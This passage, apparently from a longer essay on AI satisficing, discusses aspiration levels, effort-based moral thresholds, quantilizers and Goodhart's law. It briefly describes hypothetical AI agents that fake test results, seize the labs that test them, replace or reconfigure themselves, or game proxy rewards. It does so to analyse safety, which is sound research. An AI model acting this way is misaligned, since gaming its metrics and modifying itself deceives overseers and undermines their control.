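Comparative thresholds in general require this accuracy, because an agent can't tell whether it is within 10 percent of the best without some idea of how good the best is. Mason and colleagues prove that finding all the arms near the best is harder than finding all the arms above a fixed threshold. In both cases the agent has to try each arm often enough to tell whether it is above the threshold, but with a comparative threshold it must also make sure that no other arm is good enough to raise the threshold above an arm it has already accepted.

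Simon's house seller only needs to know what price he would accept. If he had to accept any offer within 10 percent of the best he could get, he would have to find out what the best offer was likely to be. An agent with a comparative threshold may settle for less than the best outcome, but it has to search for that outcome much as a maximizer would.

An upper limit on M can reduce the work. If only 100,000 people have the disease, 90,000 cures certainly satisfy a 90 percent rule, and the agent needn't find out whether it could have cured everyone. The charity could also let the agent compare its plan with the best plan it has found so far. But then the agent could lower its own standard by searching less, and getting better at searching would raise the standard even if the available outcomes stayed the same.

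Sometimes there is no best outcome. Suppose the charity has a fund that grows by 5 percent a year, the price of a cure stays the same, and there will always be more patients. Whenever it spends the money, it could have cured more people by waiting another year. M then doesn't exist, and neither does a threshold defined by a fixed gap, a share or a range. Treating M as infinite doesn't help, because no finite number of cures is within 10 of infinity or equal to 90 percent of it. A maximizer has the same problem, and if it keeps waiting for something better, it will never cure anyone. An absolute threshold avoids this problem because the charity can wait until the fund will pay for 10,000 cures and then spend it.

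In other cases, the outcomes approach a limit without reaching it. An agent might be able to raise its chance of success to 90 percent, 99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on, but never to 100. Every option is again worse than some other option, so a strict maximizer has no acceptable choice. But a designer can use the limit in place of M. If certain success is worth 100 and the fixed gap is 10, the agent can stop at a 90 percent chance. Bostrom's ten-paperclip agent is in this position, so a comparative threshold would keep it from endless pursuit.

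Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes how people add constraints of their own when their circumstances don't define a best option. Someone looking for a house decides how long to look, how much to spend and which neighbourhoods to consider, and knocks only on doors with "for sale" signs. The charity could do the same by resolving to spend its fund within 20 years. There would then be a best outcome, and the threshold could be 90 percent of it. But the threshold would depend mostly on the deadline. With a limit of 50 years instead of 20, both the fund and the threshold would be more than four times as large.

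### Levels that rise with success

A designer who doesn't know M might let the agent learn from experience what counts as enough. Simon's aspiration level is a threshold of this kind. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. It can end up at the best available outcome even though it isn't defined in terms of that outcome.

Suppose an agent has five treatment plans, which would cure 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 patients a year. Each year it considers them in that order and takes the first that reaches its level. The level starts at 50, rises by 10 after every success, and falls by 10 after a failure.

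| Year | Level | Plans that reach it | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55, 70, 85, 100 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 70, 85, 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 70, 85, 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 85, 100 | 85 |
| 5 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 110 | none | none |

After the failure in year 7, the level drops back to 100 and the best plan passes again. From year 5 on, the agent never accepts anything except the best plan, although nobody told it to maximize or told it how good the best plan was.

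In his 1955 paper, Simon noted that changes in the aspiration level would tend to bring about a "near-uniqueness" of satisfactory solutions. If only one option passes, it must be the best of those the agent is considering, because any option at least as good as an acceptable one is also acceptable. Simon didn't state this conclusion. He distinguished the options open to an organism from the ones it considers, and suggested that an organism that finds satisfactory options easily might consider fewer of them instead of raising its level. It could then settle on the best of a small set and never learn of a much better option outside it. Simon also called the principle about rising levels vague.

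The outcome depends on how the level rises. Suppose the level starts at 50 and moves halfway toward whatever the agent has just achieved. If the agent takes the plan that cures 55, the level rises to 52.5, then 53.75, and so on toward 55. This level also rises after every success, but it never goes above what the agent has already achieved. The plan that cures 55 therefore always passes, so the agent keeps choosing it and never tries the others.

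In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) prove general results about this difference. Their agent repeatedly faces the same bandit problem, with finitely many arms, and judges each arm by comparing its past payoffs with the agent's current aspiration level. They call the level "realistic" if it keeps moving toward the best average payoff found so far. A realistic agent may choose a worse arm forever, like the agent that stays at 55 cures. They call the level "ambitious" if it starts very high, or if the agent occasionally sets it a fixed amount above the best average so far.

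When the level is realistic and occasionally gets this upward push, the agent ends up choosing the best arms almost all the time, with probability 1, whatever rewards the arms give and wherever the level started. Each push makes the agent dissatisfied with its current arm, so it tries others, and then the level settles toward the best average it has found. The pushes can become rarer over time, as long as they never stop. A very high starting level also works, but less reliably, because how high it needs to be depends on the arms. An ambitious level that isn't realistic doesn't work, because all the arms seem about equally disappointing and the agent keeps switching among them.

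Among the results on learned thresholds, these theorems give the strongest support for step 3. They apply to an agent that starts as a satisficer, has no beliefs about the probabilities of different payoffs, and never tries to work out the best long-run plan. But they describe what happens in the limit, when the same choice recurs indefinitely. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many options and a high aspiration level, the agent would keep trying arbitrary new ones forever. They expect a result similar to the theorems to hold in this case if nearby options have similar payoffs, as when a seller who has tried a price of $20 can guess what would happen at $20.01. An agent that makes a few large and unrepeatable decisions may never get close to the limit.

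An aspiration level can also turn satisficing into maximizing even when it is well below the best outcome. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) studies arms that pay either 1 or 0. The agent scores each arm by subtracting the aspiration level from the arm's average payoff so far and multiplying the result by the number of times it has tried the arm, then picks the arm with the highest score. In one example, the agent has tried one arm seven times with an average of 0.4, and a second arm twice with an average of 0.6. With a level of 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the first arm even though the second has done better. With a level of 0.5, the scores are −0.7 and 0.2, so it chooses the better arm.

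Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a level optimal if it lies halfway between the true averages of the best and second-best arms. Only the best arm reaches that level, so satisficing and optimizing are the same. They show that the agent's regret, its total expected loss compared with always choosing the best arm, then stays below a finite limit however long it plays. Without advance information about the payoffs, regret has to keep growing with the number of trials. In simulations, two arms paid out 50.1 and 49.9 percent of the time. After about a million trials, the agent chose the better arm in nearly every run.

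Any level between the averages of the two best arms works, and the level can vary at first as long as it eventually settles in that range. If the best arm averages 0.9 and the next 0.2, a level of 0.25 is enough, although it is less than a third of the best. This is a more extreme version of the two-drug problem. Someone who checked only the ratio of threshold to maximum would think this agent was satisficing by a very modest standard. But a designer would normally have to know something about the best two arms to choose such a level on purpose, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi admit that having this information is a type of "cheating".

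If the aspiration level is too high for any arm to reach, the agent never settles on one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) shows that choosing by this kind of score is equivalent to estimating each arm's value as a weighted average of the aspiration level and the arm's past payoffs. The past payoffs get more weight as the agent spends a larger share of its trials on the arm. When the agent stops trying an arm, its estimate therefore drifts back toward the level. If the level is out of reach, the estimates for neglected arms rise until the agent returns to them, and it keeps exploring. In simulations, adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced regret. An agent with an impossible standard therefore has a practical reason to lower it to near the best it can do, and so to approach the maximum from above.

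Recent machine learning work has deliberately used a rising threshold as a step toward maximizing. *Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) first trains several small networks whose estimates of future reward cannot exceed a "good enough" baseline plus a margin. The baseline follows the returns the agent has achieved, and Çiftçi compares it to Simon's aspiration level. A larger network then learns from the small networks' average and continues training with a standard maximizing method. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, none of the runs failed badly, while half of the runs with ordinary deep Q-learning did. Without the final maximizing stage, performance was 15 percent lower.

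On another task, where rewards were rare, every *Sat-EnQ* run got the lowest possible score, while ordinary deep Q-learning succeeded 95 percent of the time. Çiftçi argues that the cautious updates prevented the exploration needed to find the rewards. The agent stuck at 55 cures has much the same problem, because a threshold that follows past success gives it little reason to look for a kind of success it has never had. The comparison is loose because the baseline in *Sat-EnQ* limits the agent's estimates and doesn't determine when it stops.

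None of these results shows that a level *should* rise with success. Schmidtz observes that people's standards for what is good enough tend to rise with their expectations, and thinks this can be tragic, because it can keep them from appreciating how well their lives are going. He accepts that setting higher goals as they become attainable is rational. He finds it harder to see why anyone should also raise their standard for a satisfactory situation, though he wonders whether people can psychologically do one without the other.

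His examples from house-hunting include both kinds of response. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that he was too pessimistic, raise his aspiration level and keep looking. But the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted before he began looking, and resolved to take the first house that had at least 85 percent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 percent, and he bought it and stayed. Rosenberg measured houses against his own list rather than against the best house on the market, so his threshold was absolute. A house-building boom would have made it easier to meet but would not have raised it.

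A designer could try to separate goals from standards in the same way, by raising the charity's target each year but keeping the number of cures that counts as enough fixed. For a machine, this helps only if the rising target guides the charity's planning and not the agent's choices. If the agent pursues the target, it will push toward the maximum as the target rises, whatever number its designers have labelled "enough".

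## Setting the threshold by effort or cost

Satisficing can permit an agent to make things much worse for no reason. Bradley raised this objection in 2006 and called the problem the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Suppose the outcome will be worth 100 if a man stays on his couch and 20 if he gets up and interferes. If 20 counts as good enough, satisficing permits him to interfere. Comparative thresholds have the same problem, since a rule that accepts 20 percent of the best outcome also permits this.

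*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater, 2024) retells Mulgan's version. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff, and an agent can stop it either by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track or by shooting a bystander named Bob, whose body will block the way. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it achieves about 90 percent of the possible good. A 90 percent rule therefore permits the agent to murder Bob, even though the sandbag would save the ten without killing anyone.

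Percentage thresholds ignore how much an act burdens the agent. Hurka complained that they let an agent stop even when doing the rest would be no burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that they can also be too demanding. If six people are drowning and someone can save them only by dying, a rule requiring two thirds of the possible good may oblige her to die for four of them. Several philosophers have therefore argued that doing less than the best is enough only when doing the best would be burdensome.

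### Chappell's effort ceiling

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, proposes that morality can demand only a limited amount of willpower, or mental effort, which he calls X. He counts an act as permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that takes no more willpower than X or the act itself, whichever is greater. He distinguishes several senses of "ought" and uses "permissible" in the one connected with blame.

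An agent must therefore do at least as much good as it can without exceeding the effort ceiling. If it goes above the ceiling, it must do the most good it can with the effort it actually makes. The man on the couch has to stay there, because staying is better and takes no more effort. Shooting Bob is forbidden as long as pushing the sandbag is no harder. Going above the ceiling to do more good is supererogatory, meaning admirable but beyond duty, so an effortless act can never be supererogatory.

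Chappell prefers to measure burden by effort rather than lost welfare. He means the effort of getting yourself to the gym, not of lifting the weights once you are there. In one of his examples, two people would lose the same part of their savings to charity. One has to decide to donate. The other set up the payment while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and only has to refrain from cancelling it. Chappell thinks morality is more demanding for the first person, though the money is the same. Similarly, exercise can be hard for a lazy person to start even when it benefits them and feels good at the time.

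Chappell's remaining argument is that a morality that lets rich people keep their money costs the poor far more than a stricter one would cost the rich, yet nobody complains that it demands too much of the poor. He thinks this is because it doesn't require the poor to *do* anything difficult.

The ceiling on effort, X, varies from person to person. Chappell sets it at the willpower an agent must be willing to exert to show adequate concern for others, and he leaves the question of how much concern is adequate to a separate theory of blame. A selfish man can't use his selfishness as an excuse, because he needs a lot of effort to treat people decently and his ceiling is therefore high. If he becomes kinder and decent behaviour takes a quarter of the effort it used to, his ceiling also falls to a quarter of what it was.

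At the other extreme, Chappell accepts that someone who can do the most good without any effort must do it. He tests this on Adam, who has swallowed a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and attachments. Adam can save either five strangers or his best friend. He judges that saving the five would be better and feels no resistance to doing so, though he knows that he will be devastated for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. Chappell is inclined to say that Adam must save the five, because the pill has removed the excuse of human weakness. If Adam lets the strangers die, he is choosing to count their interests for less.

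Many people imagine a capable machine as permanently in Adam's condition, but without the grief he feels afterwards. For readers who think Adam may save his friend, Chappell offers an alternative measure of burden that combines effort with lost welfare. This measure would count Adam's later misery, but it would make no difference for a machine that has no welfare to lose.

### Slater's objections

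In 2020, Slater objected that this theory is too strict with people who do more than they have to. Suppose a son has no duty to take his mother out, but does so anyway. Her favourite restaurant would produce slightly more total happiness than his, for the same effort. He acts wrongly under Chappell's rule if he takes her to his own favourite, although staying at home would have been permissible.

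In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) explains why this is hard to fix. Suppose a woman gives all her savings to medical research because her mother worked on the disease, although a hunger charity would do slightly more good. If her preference is too slight to count as a difference in burden, she acts wrongly. If it does count, a slight dislike must count too, and then a man who risks his life in a burning building is permitted to rescue two people and leave a third behind because he slightly dislikes that person.

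Slater's 2024 objection raises the problem of the murders again. Suppose an agent can do nothing, spend five units of effort to do 10 units of good, or spend slightly more effort to do 10,000. If morality requires no effort here, Chappell's rule permits doing only 10 units of good, because nothing better is available for the same effort. But Chappell says it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. In Bob's case, Chappell can raise the ceiling on required effort, since people would blame someone who couldn't be bothered to push a sandbag.

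But Slater describes a case where nobody would blame the agent for doing nothing. A building is about to collapse on two children, and the agent can save one or both only by letting it crush her arms. Saving the second child also means catching his cold, so it is very slightly harder. The rule lets her give up her arms, save one child, and leave the other to die so that she can avoid a cold.

One repair Slater considers is that an agent who goes above the ceiling should do the most good available at *roughly* that level of effort. Suppose a donor finds it about equally hard to give any amount from £50 to £99, but noticeably harder to give £100. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, the rule lets him give £99, which saves one child and buys her some toys. The rule could also require him to consider what he could do with slightly more effort than £99 takes, but he might then have to repeat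 this at each new level and end up giving away almost everything.

A more promising repair is to require the harder act whenever it does enough extra good per unit of extra effort. Slater objects that effort depends on psychology. Suppose an agent can reach either the gun or the sandbag only by a path on which she will lose her legs, so she has no duty to do anything. She hates Bob so much that turning away from the gun would take enormous willpower. The extra good per unit of extra effort may then be too low to require the sandbag, in which case her hatred makes it permissible to kill him. Slater points out that measuring effort by what a *typical* person would need abandons much of the reason for caring about effort, which was that moral demands burden the particular person who has to meet them.

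### Weber's ratio

Weber thinks the ceiling itself is the mistake, and he gives two examples. In the first, a billing error has left him with a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. The effort of taking her the flowers is well below any sensible ceiling, so Chappell's rule requires it. Weber thinks nobody should blame him for staying in his chair.

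In the second example, he is stuck on a railway track and can save himself only by blowing up the approaching train, which is full of people. Letting it hit him is about as burdensome as an act can be, but Weber says he must do it. Chappell may have an answer, since his ceiling rises wherever blame would be appropriate, and most people would blame a man who blew up a full train to save himself. But the ceiling then depends on how much good is at stake, and Chappell gives no formula for that.

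Weber does give one. Suppose that act *a* has a better outcome than act *b* but is more burdensome. The burden-utility ratio is the extra good divided by the extra burden:

BUR(a, b) = [goodness(a) − goodness(b)] / [burdens(a) − burdens(b)]

On Weber's view, an act is permissible if and only if no equally or less burdensome alternative has a better outcome, and no better but more burdensome alternative has a high enough ratio of added good to added burden. Weber doesn't say how high the ratio must be, or whether burdens are lost welfare or effort. The flowers fall short because they do so little good, while sparing the train easily meets the requirement. The rescuer who gives up her arms must also save the second child, because a life is worth far more than avoiding a cold.

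Weber acknowledges that his rule has the same structure as one that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982. Scheffler's "agent-centred prerogative" lets each person give his own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple. If the multiple is ten, he may keep one unit of good for himself rather than produce up to ten for others. Scheffler justifies this on the grounds that people see the world from their own point of view and care disproportionately about their own projects. Weber wants to avoid relying on this justification. He wants his rule to be compatible with a fully impartial account of what people have most reason to do, so he treats it as an account of when blame is appropriate.

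Removing the ceiling doesn't seem to help with the woman who hates Bob, at least if her reluctance counts as a burden. The rule can also require a great deal in total. If giving €50 to save a life is worth it, so is giving the next €50, and the donor may owe €1,050 for 21 lives and much more after that. The philosopher Ulla Wessels suggested a "bulk discount", which would raise the required ratio for people who already carry heavy burdens. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because each €50 hurts more as the donor gets poorer. For burdens measured in hours of strenuous work, he sees no reason to treat the twenty-first hour differently from the first if it takes no more willpower and the person has that willpower left. Few people could work that way, but a machine that doesn't tire might.

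### What happens when burdens shrink

Suppose a person and a machine have the same three options, and each is a hundred times less burdensome for the machine.

| Option | Good done | Burden for the person | Burden for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 150 | 5 | 0.05 |
| C | 160 | 20 | 0.20 |

With a ceiling of 5, the person may stop at B, which is the best option within the ceiling. With a required ratio of 5 units of good per unit of burden, he may also stop at B. Going from A to B gains 50 units of good for 4 units of burden, a ratio of 12.5, so A is not enough. Going from B to C gains 10 units of good for 15 units of burden, a ratio of about 0.67, so he doesn't have to go further.

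The machine must choose C under both rules. All three options are far below the ceiling, and C is the best of them. Going from B to C now gains 10 units of good for 0.15 units of burden, a ratio of about 67. A much smaller reduction in burdens would have been enough, since the ceiling requires C once they fall to a quarter of the person's, and the ratio requires it once they fall to about an eighth.

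If the burdens are exactly zero, Weber's ratio would require dividing by zero, so only his first test applies. That test forbids an act when an equally burdensome alternative has a better outcome, which amounts to maximization when every option has zero burden. Chappell's rule gives the same result for any ceiling X, even zero, because every option falls within it. Scheffler's prerogative does too, because multiplying a burden of zero still gives zero. Wessels's discount does not help an agent that never accumulates burdens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, views that excuse people because of burdens always require them to benefit others when doing so carries no burden.

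So step 3 of the argument is true of these rules if greater capability makes good acts less burdensome. They can even be stricter than a fixed gap, which always permits some shortfall. But capability can also grow because the same effort does more good, and then the two rules can give different results. If the good in the table is multiplied by 100 and the person's burdens stay the same, the ceiling still lets him stop at B, which is 94 percent of the best. The ratio from B to C rises to about 67, so Weber's rule requires C, although C is as hard for him as before.

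The charity's agent faces a longer version of the same choice. Suppose each round of treatment cures half of the patients who are still ill, each cure is worth one unit of good, and each round burdens the agent by one unit. With a ceiling of 5, the agent must complete five rounds, which leaves about 3 percent of the patients ill. With a required ratio of 5, it must start another round whenever that round would cure at least five people, so it stops with about six patients still ill. Both results hold whether the agent starts with 100 patients or 100,000.

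So as long as the burden of each round stays the same, the ceiling behaves like a simple share and the ratio like a fixed gap. If the burden falls to a hundredth of a unit, the ceiling requires up to 500 rounds, and the ratio requires another round whenever the expected gain is at least a twentieth of a cure. For practical purposes, the agent must then continue until everyone is well.

Neither the excuse nor Slater's objections apply to an agent without burdens. If pushing the sandbag and shooting Bob are equally effortless for a machine, none of these rules lets it shoot Bob. A machine with no interests can't appeal to these rules either. A common complaint about Scheffler's view is that it would let a person kill two others to save himself unless it adds a separate rule against killing.

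An old objection to maximizing is that it can *require* killing. If a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five, with no other bad effects, a maximizer would have to do it. Under Chappell's rule, ordinary reluctance sometimes excuses people from such acts. He thinks a typical person could have a duty to divert a runaway trolley onto one man to save five, but no duty to push a man off a bridge to save them, because most people find pushing so much harder. A machine that finds both equally easy would have to push, so the objection returns.

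### Could anything burden a machine?

Chappell's account counts effort of will, so it doesn't cover computation or energy, the obvious candidates for a machine's effort. Running a processor for longer is more like lifting weights than like getting oneself to the gym. A machine might have something closer to reluctance, such as a trained aversion that takes extra reasoning to overcome, but it is unclear whether overcoming it would be an effort of will. A designer could set the theory aside and count energy anyway. If the burdens in the person's column were units of energy, the rule would let the machine stop at B until more efficient hardware cut its energy use to about an eighth, and would then require C.

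The people who run the machine bear the cost of its energy. But if the 160 units of good for option C already account for this cost, subtracting it again as a burden counts it twice. Scheffler's prerogative deliberately allows this double counting when the burden falls on the agent. A donor's loss already counts in the outcome as one person's loss among many, and the donor may give it extra weight because it is his own. Only losses to the agent, and perhaps to people close to him, get this extra weight. If a bystander can save either you or two strangers, he can't cite your death as his reason for abandoning the strangers, even though you could cite it if the choice were yours.

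A machine seems to be in the bystander's position. If option C placed the extra 15 units of burden on the charity's nurses, they might be entitled to refuse, but a machine that assigns their shifts and gives everyone's interests equal weight would have to choose C. This seems wrong, and the natural reply is that the machine acts on the nurses' behalf. An accountant doesn't have to give away a client's savings just because the accountant would lose nothing. If the machine works for the charity, the limits on what the charity and its staff must sacrifice could apply to the machine's decisions too.

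This is the most plausible way to keep burdens in the rule, and it would let the machine stop at B, but only as long as people carry the burden. If machines also take over the nurses' work, C becomes easy for everybody and the rule requires it.

Another option is to give extra weight to costs that the machine imposes on anyone, including the people it is trying to help. These costs need not shrink as the machine becomes more capable. But this would limit what the machine may do to people, which has a different justification from sparing an agent who has done enough. Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, separates two corresponding objections to utilitarianism. The first is that it makes agents sacrifice the projects that give their lives meaning. He thinks this objection is powerful for humans but weak for robots, because designers can largely choose whether a robot has such projects.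 The second is that it lets one person suffer for the benefit of others, which he considers just as serious when the agent is a robot.

Chappell's ceiling is also hard to apply to machines, because it depends on how much effort the agent would have to make to avoid blame, and it isn't clear that anyone can appropriately blame a machine. If nobody can, the ceiling is undefined and the rule doesn't determine what the machine must do. If somebody can, a machine without selfishness or laziness needs no effort to show adequate concern, so its ceiling is zero, but it must still choose the best option that takes no effort. A machine with bad aims would get a higher ceiling, as a malicious person does, which seems the right verdict on the machine but won't make it behave better.

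It makes more sense to blame the people who deploy the agent. The charity might well need to make only a limited effort over its agent to escape blame, but the threshold would then apply to the charity's effort. If changing the agent's target from 60 cures to 100,000 took one keystroke and had no other drawbacks, the charity would be in the same position as Achilles at his keypad.

Slater considered measuring effort by a typical person's psychology as a way to protect Bob, and the idea might seem to suit machines better. A machine would have to do only as much good as a typical human could do with an acceptable effort. For the charity's agent, that might mean 60 cures a year, however many it could provide. This avoids maximization only by turning the effort ceiling into an absolute threshold at roughly human level, and it lets the agent leave 99,940 people ill. Under Weber's ratio, however,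 the machine must cure everyone it can if each cure is worth the effort that a typical person would need to provide it and that effort stays the same from one patient to the next.

A designer could also make work a burden for the machine by giving it projects of its own or a real reluctance to work. Grau argues that it may be immoral to create a moral robot and then burden it with projects that it would have to give up for the sake of others. A numerical penalty for effort would avoid this problem, and a large enough penalty would make the machine stop at B. But the penalty wouldn't spare the machine any real burden, so the designer would have to justify its size in some other way, such as by its effect on safety.

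Built-in burdens may not last if the machine can alter itself. Chappell discusses what Adam must do once he has taken the pill, but not whether he must take it. If taking it is easy and would lead him to do more good overall, Chappell's rule seems to require it, because taking it is within his ceiling and has a better outcome than refusing. Likewise, a machine that found C too burdensome, but could remove the burden by changing a setting, would have to change the setting and then do C.

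## Checking whether Goodhart failures return

Chappell's ceiling and Weber's ratio both require an agent without burdens to bring about the best outcome it can, and a 90 percent share requires it to come fairly close. The risk that Goodhart failures return under such rules depends more on how few options meet the threshold than on how close the threshold is to the best outcome. An agent that picks at random from thousands of ordinary plans will rarely choose one with a wildly inflated score. If only two or three plans pass, one of them may have passed because its score was inflated.

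### How few options pass

The acceptable share, q, is the proportion of available options that reach the threshold. Suppose the charity's agent compares N treatment plans under a 90 percent rule, so T = 0.9M. If the plans' values are spread evenly between zero and the best value, M, then q is about 10 percent however many plans the agent compares, because only plans in the top tenth of the range reach the threshold.

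Good plans are often rarer than that. In an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the proportion of plans worth more than x is e<sup>−x</sup>. Only one plan in N is worth more than ln N, so that is roughly the value of the best. The threshold is then 0.9 ln N, and

q = e<sup>−0.9 ln N</sup> = N<sup>−0.9</sup>

Values can also be heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than in an exponential distribution. For example, one breakthrough might be worth more than all the ordinary plans together. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, the proportion of plans worth more than x is 1/x. The best of N plans is worth roughly N, so the threshold is about 0.9N and about one plan passes.

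| How values are distributed | q for 1,000 options | Options that pass | q for 1,000,000 options | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Exponential | 0.002 | 2 | 0.000004 | 4 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |

These are typical figures, and the best plan in a particular batch can be much better or worse. The threshold is 90 percent of the best in every row, but the number of plans that pass out of a million ranges from one to 100,000. Lowering the percentage may not help much. In the Pareto case, only about two plans in a million pass at 50 percent, and about ten pass at 10 percent.

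With an absolute threshold, by contrast, the proportion of plans above the fixed value stays the same if the agent only compares more plans of the same kind, and grows if its plans also get better.

### What random choice guarantees

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted set of options, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks them by its proxy, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random according to their weights. Its safety depends directly on q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

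Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind Taylor's guarantee. Let P(a) be the weight of option a in the trusted set and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding everything below the cutoff makes each remaining option at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that option a does, and harm is never negative, it follows that

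Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the trusted set's expected harm divided by q. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful.

Suppose a random choice from the trusted set has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The quantilizer's chance of disaster is then at most 0.00001 when q is 0.1, 0.0005 when q is 0.002, and 0.25 when q is 0.000004. For a million options with Pareto values, the bound is about 0.9, which is hardly a guarantee.

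The actual chance may be far lower. If one of a million equally likely plans is disastrous and four plans pass, the chance of disaster is one in four only if the disastrous plan is among the four. If harm were unrelated to the score, the overall chance would still be one in a million. But a plan can score well *because* it does harm, as when the agent takes over the laboratories that run the tests, so a designer can't assume that harm and score are unrelated.

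The bound applies only to an agent that picks at random among the passing options, but a satisficer may pick any of them. If it picks the highest-scoring plan and that plan is disastrous, disaster is certain whatever q is. A harmless-looking tie-breaker can have the same effect. Suppose the charity tells its agent to carry out the fastest plan that passes. Faking test results is faster than treating patients, so the agent will fake them even if only one of 100,000 passing plans involves fakery.

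Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, says that replacing itself with a maximizer is probably one way for a self-modifying agent to reach its threshold. MIRI replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing control to a maximizer is very rare in the trusted set, the quantilizer will rarely choose it.

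The bound also assumes that every option comes from the trusted set. Carey shows that if an agent has any chance of taking an action outside that set, there is no limit to how badly it might do. Yet a very capable agent is useful largely because it can find plans no human would have thought of. The bound applies to each choice separately, so a thousand choices with a bound of 0.0005 each have a combined bound of 0.5.

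A high threshold can still be safe when many options reach it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent in an environment where a few states are corrupt, meaning that they report false rewards. The agent picks uniformly at random among all the states whose reported reward is above a cutoff. If at most 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, a cutoff of about 0.97 limits the agent's average loss to at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two other agents could lose nearly everything in the same conditions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 3.2 percent of the states pass this cutoff, so even if all the corrupt ones are among them, they make up only about 3 percent of the agent's choices.

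Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated the top-scoring fraction q of 3,835 human demonstrations. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than one that imitated all the demonstrations, while larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation but always beat the maximizer.

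A small q can be worth the risk, which makes it tempting to keep reducing q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that doing this seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until something fails, possibly suddenly. A comparative threshold reduces q automatically whenever the agent compares more options and good ones are rare.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Taylor's bound describes the worst case. Estimating how often a proxy fails among the options that pass requires an assumption about the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy score as the sum of the true value and an error, and study the top share of options by score. That share is q when the threshold applies to the score. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between score and true value within the top share falls to about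 zero, so selecting harder is useless. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting harder does damage.

Which form applies depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two kinds of error, each independent of the true value and with a standard deviation of about 0.015. One follows an exponential distribution, and the other a power law in which the chance of an error larger than x is (0.01/x)<sup>2.5</sup> for x above 0.01. Both give a correlation of about 0.999 between score and true value over all the options, so an ordinary test of the proxy would not reveal a problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model gives the following averages.

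| Share that passes (q) | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.002 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| 0.000004 | 0.985 | 0.64 |

With the exponential error, the average levels off at a high value, which is the weak form. With the power-law error, it peaks at almost 0.99 when about 1.4 percent of the options pass, then falls toward 0.5, the value of an option picked blindly, as fewer pass. True values can't exceed 1, so a score of 2 must include an error of at least 1. Under the power law, errors that large are rare, but not much rarer for bad options than for good ones, so a very high score indicates little except a large error.

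The same error can also change the threshold. With a thousand options, the best score is typically about 1.04, so a 90 percent rule sets the threshold at about 0.93, and about 85 options pass. With a million options, one huge error typically pushes the best score to about 3, although no option is worth more than 1. The threshold rises to about 2.8, and only one or two options pass. The rule is still 90 percent, but the agent's largest overestimates now determine the threshold.

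El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If a proxy's correlation with the true goal over all options is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 supports selecting the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. They estimate that with normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the proxy informative down to about the top one in 50 billion.

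Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that bear more directly on rising thresholds. Both describe the average true value of options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that this setup could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to the average over all options. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. Raising the threshold can therefore make this satisficer useless or extremely good, depending on errors that its designer may never see.

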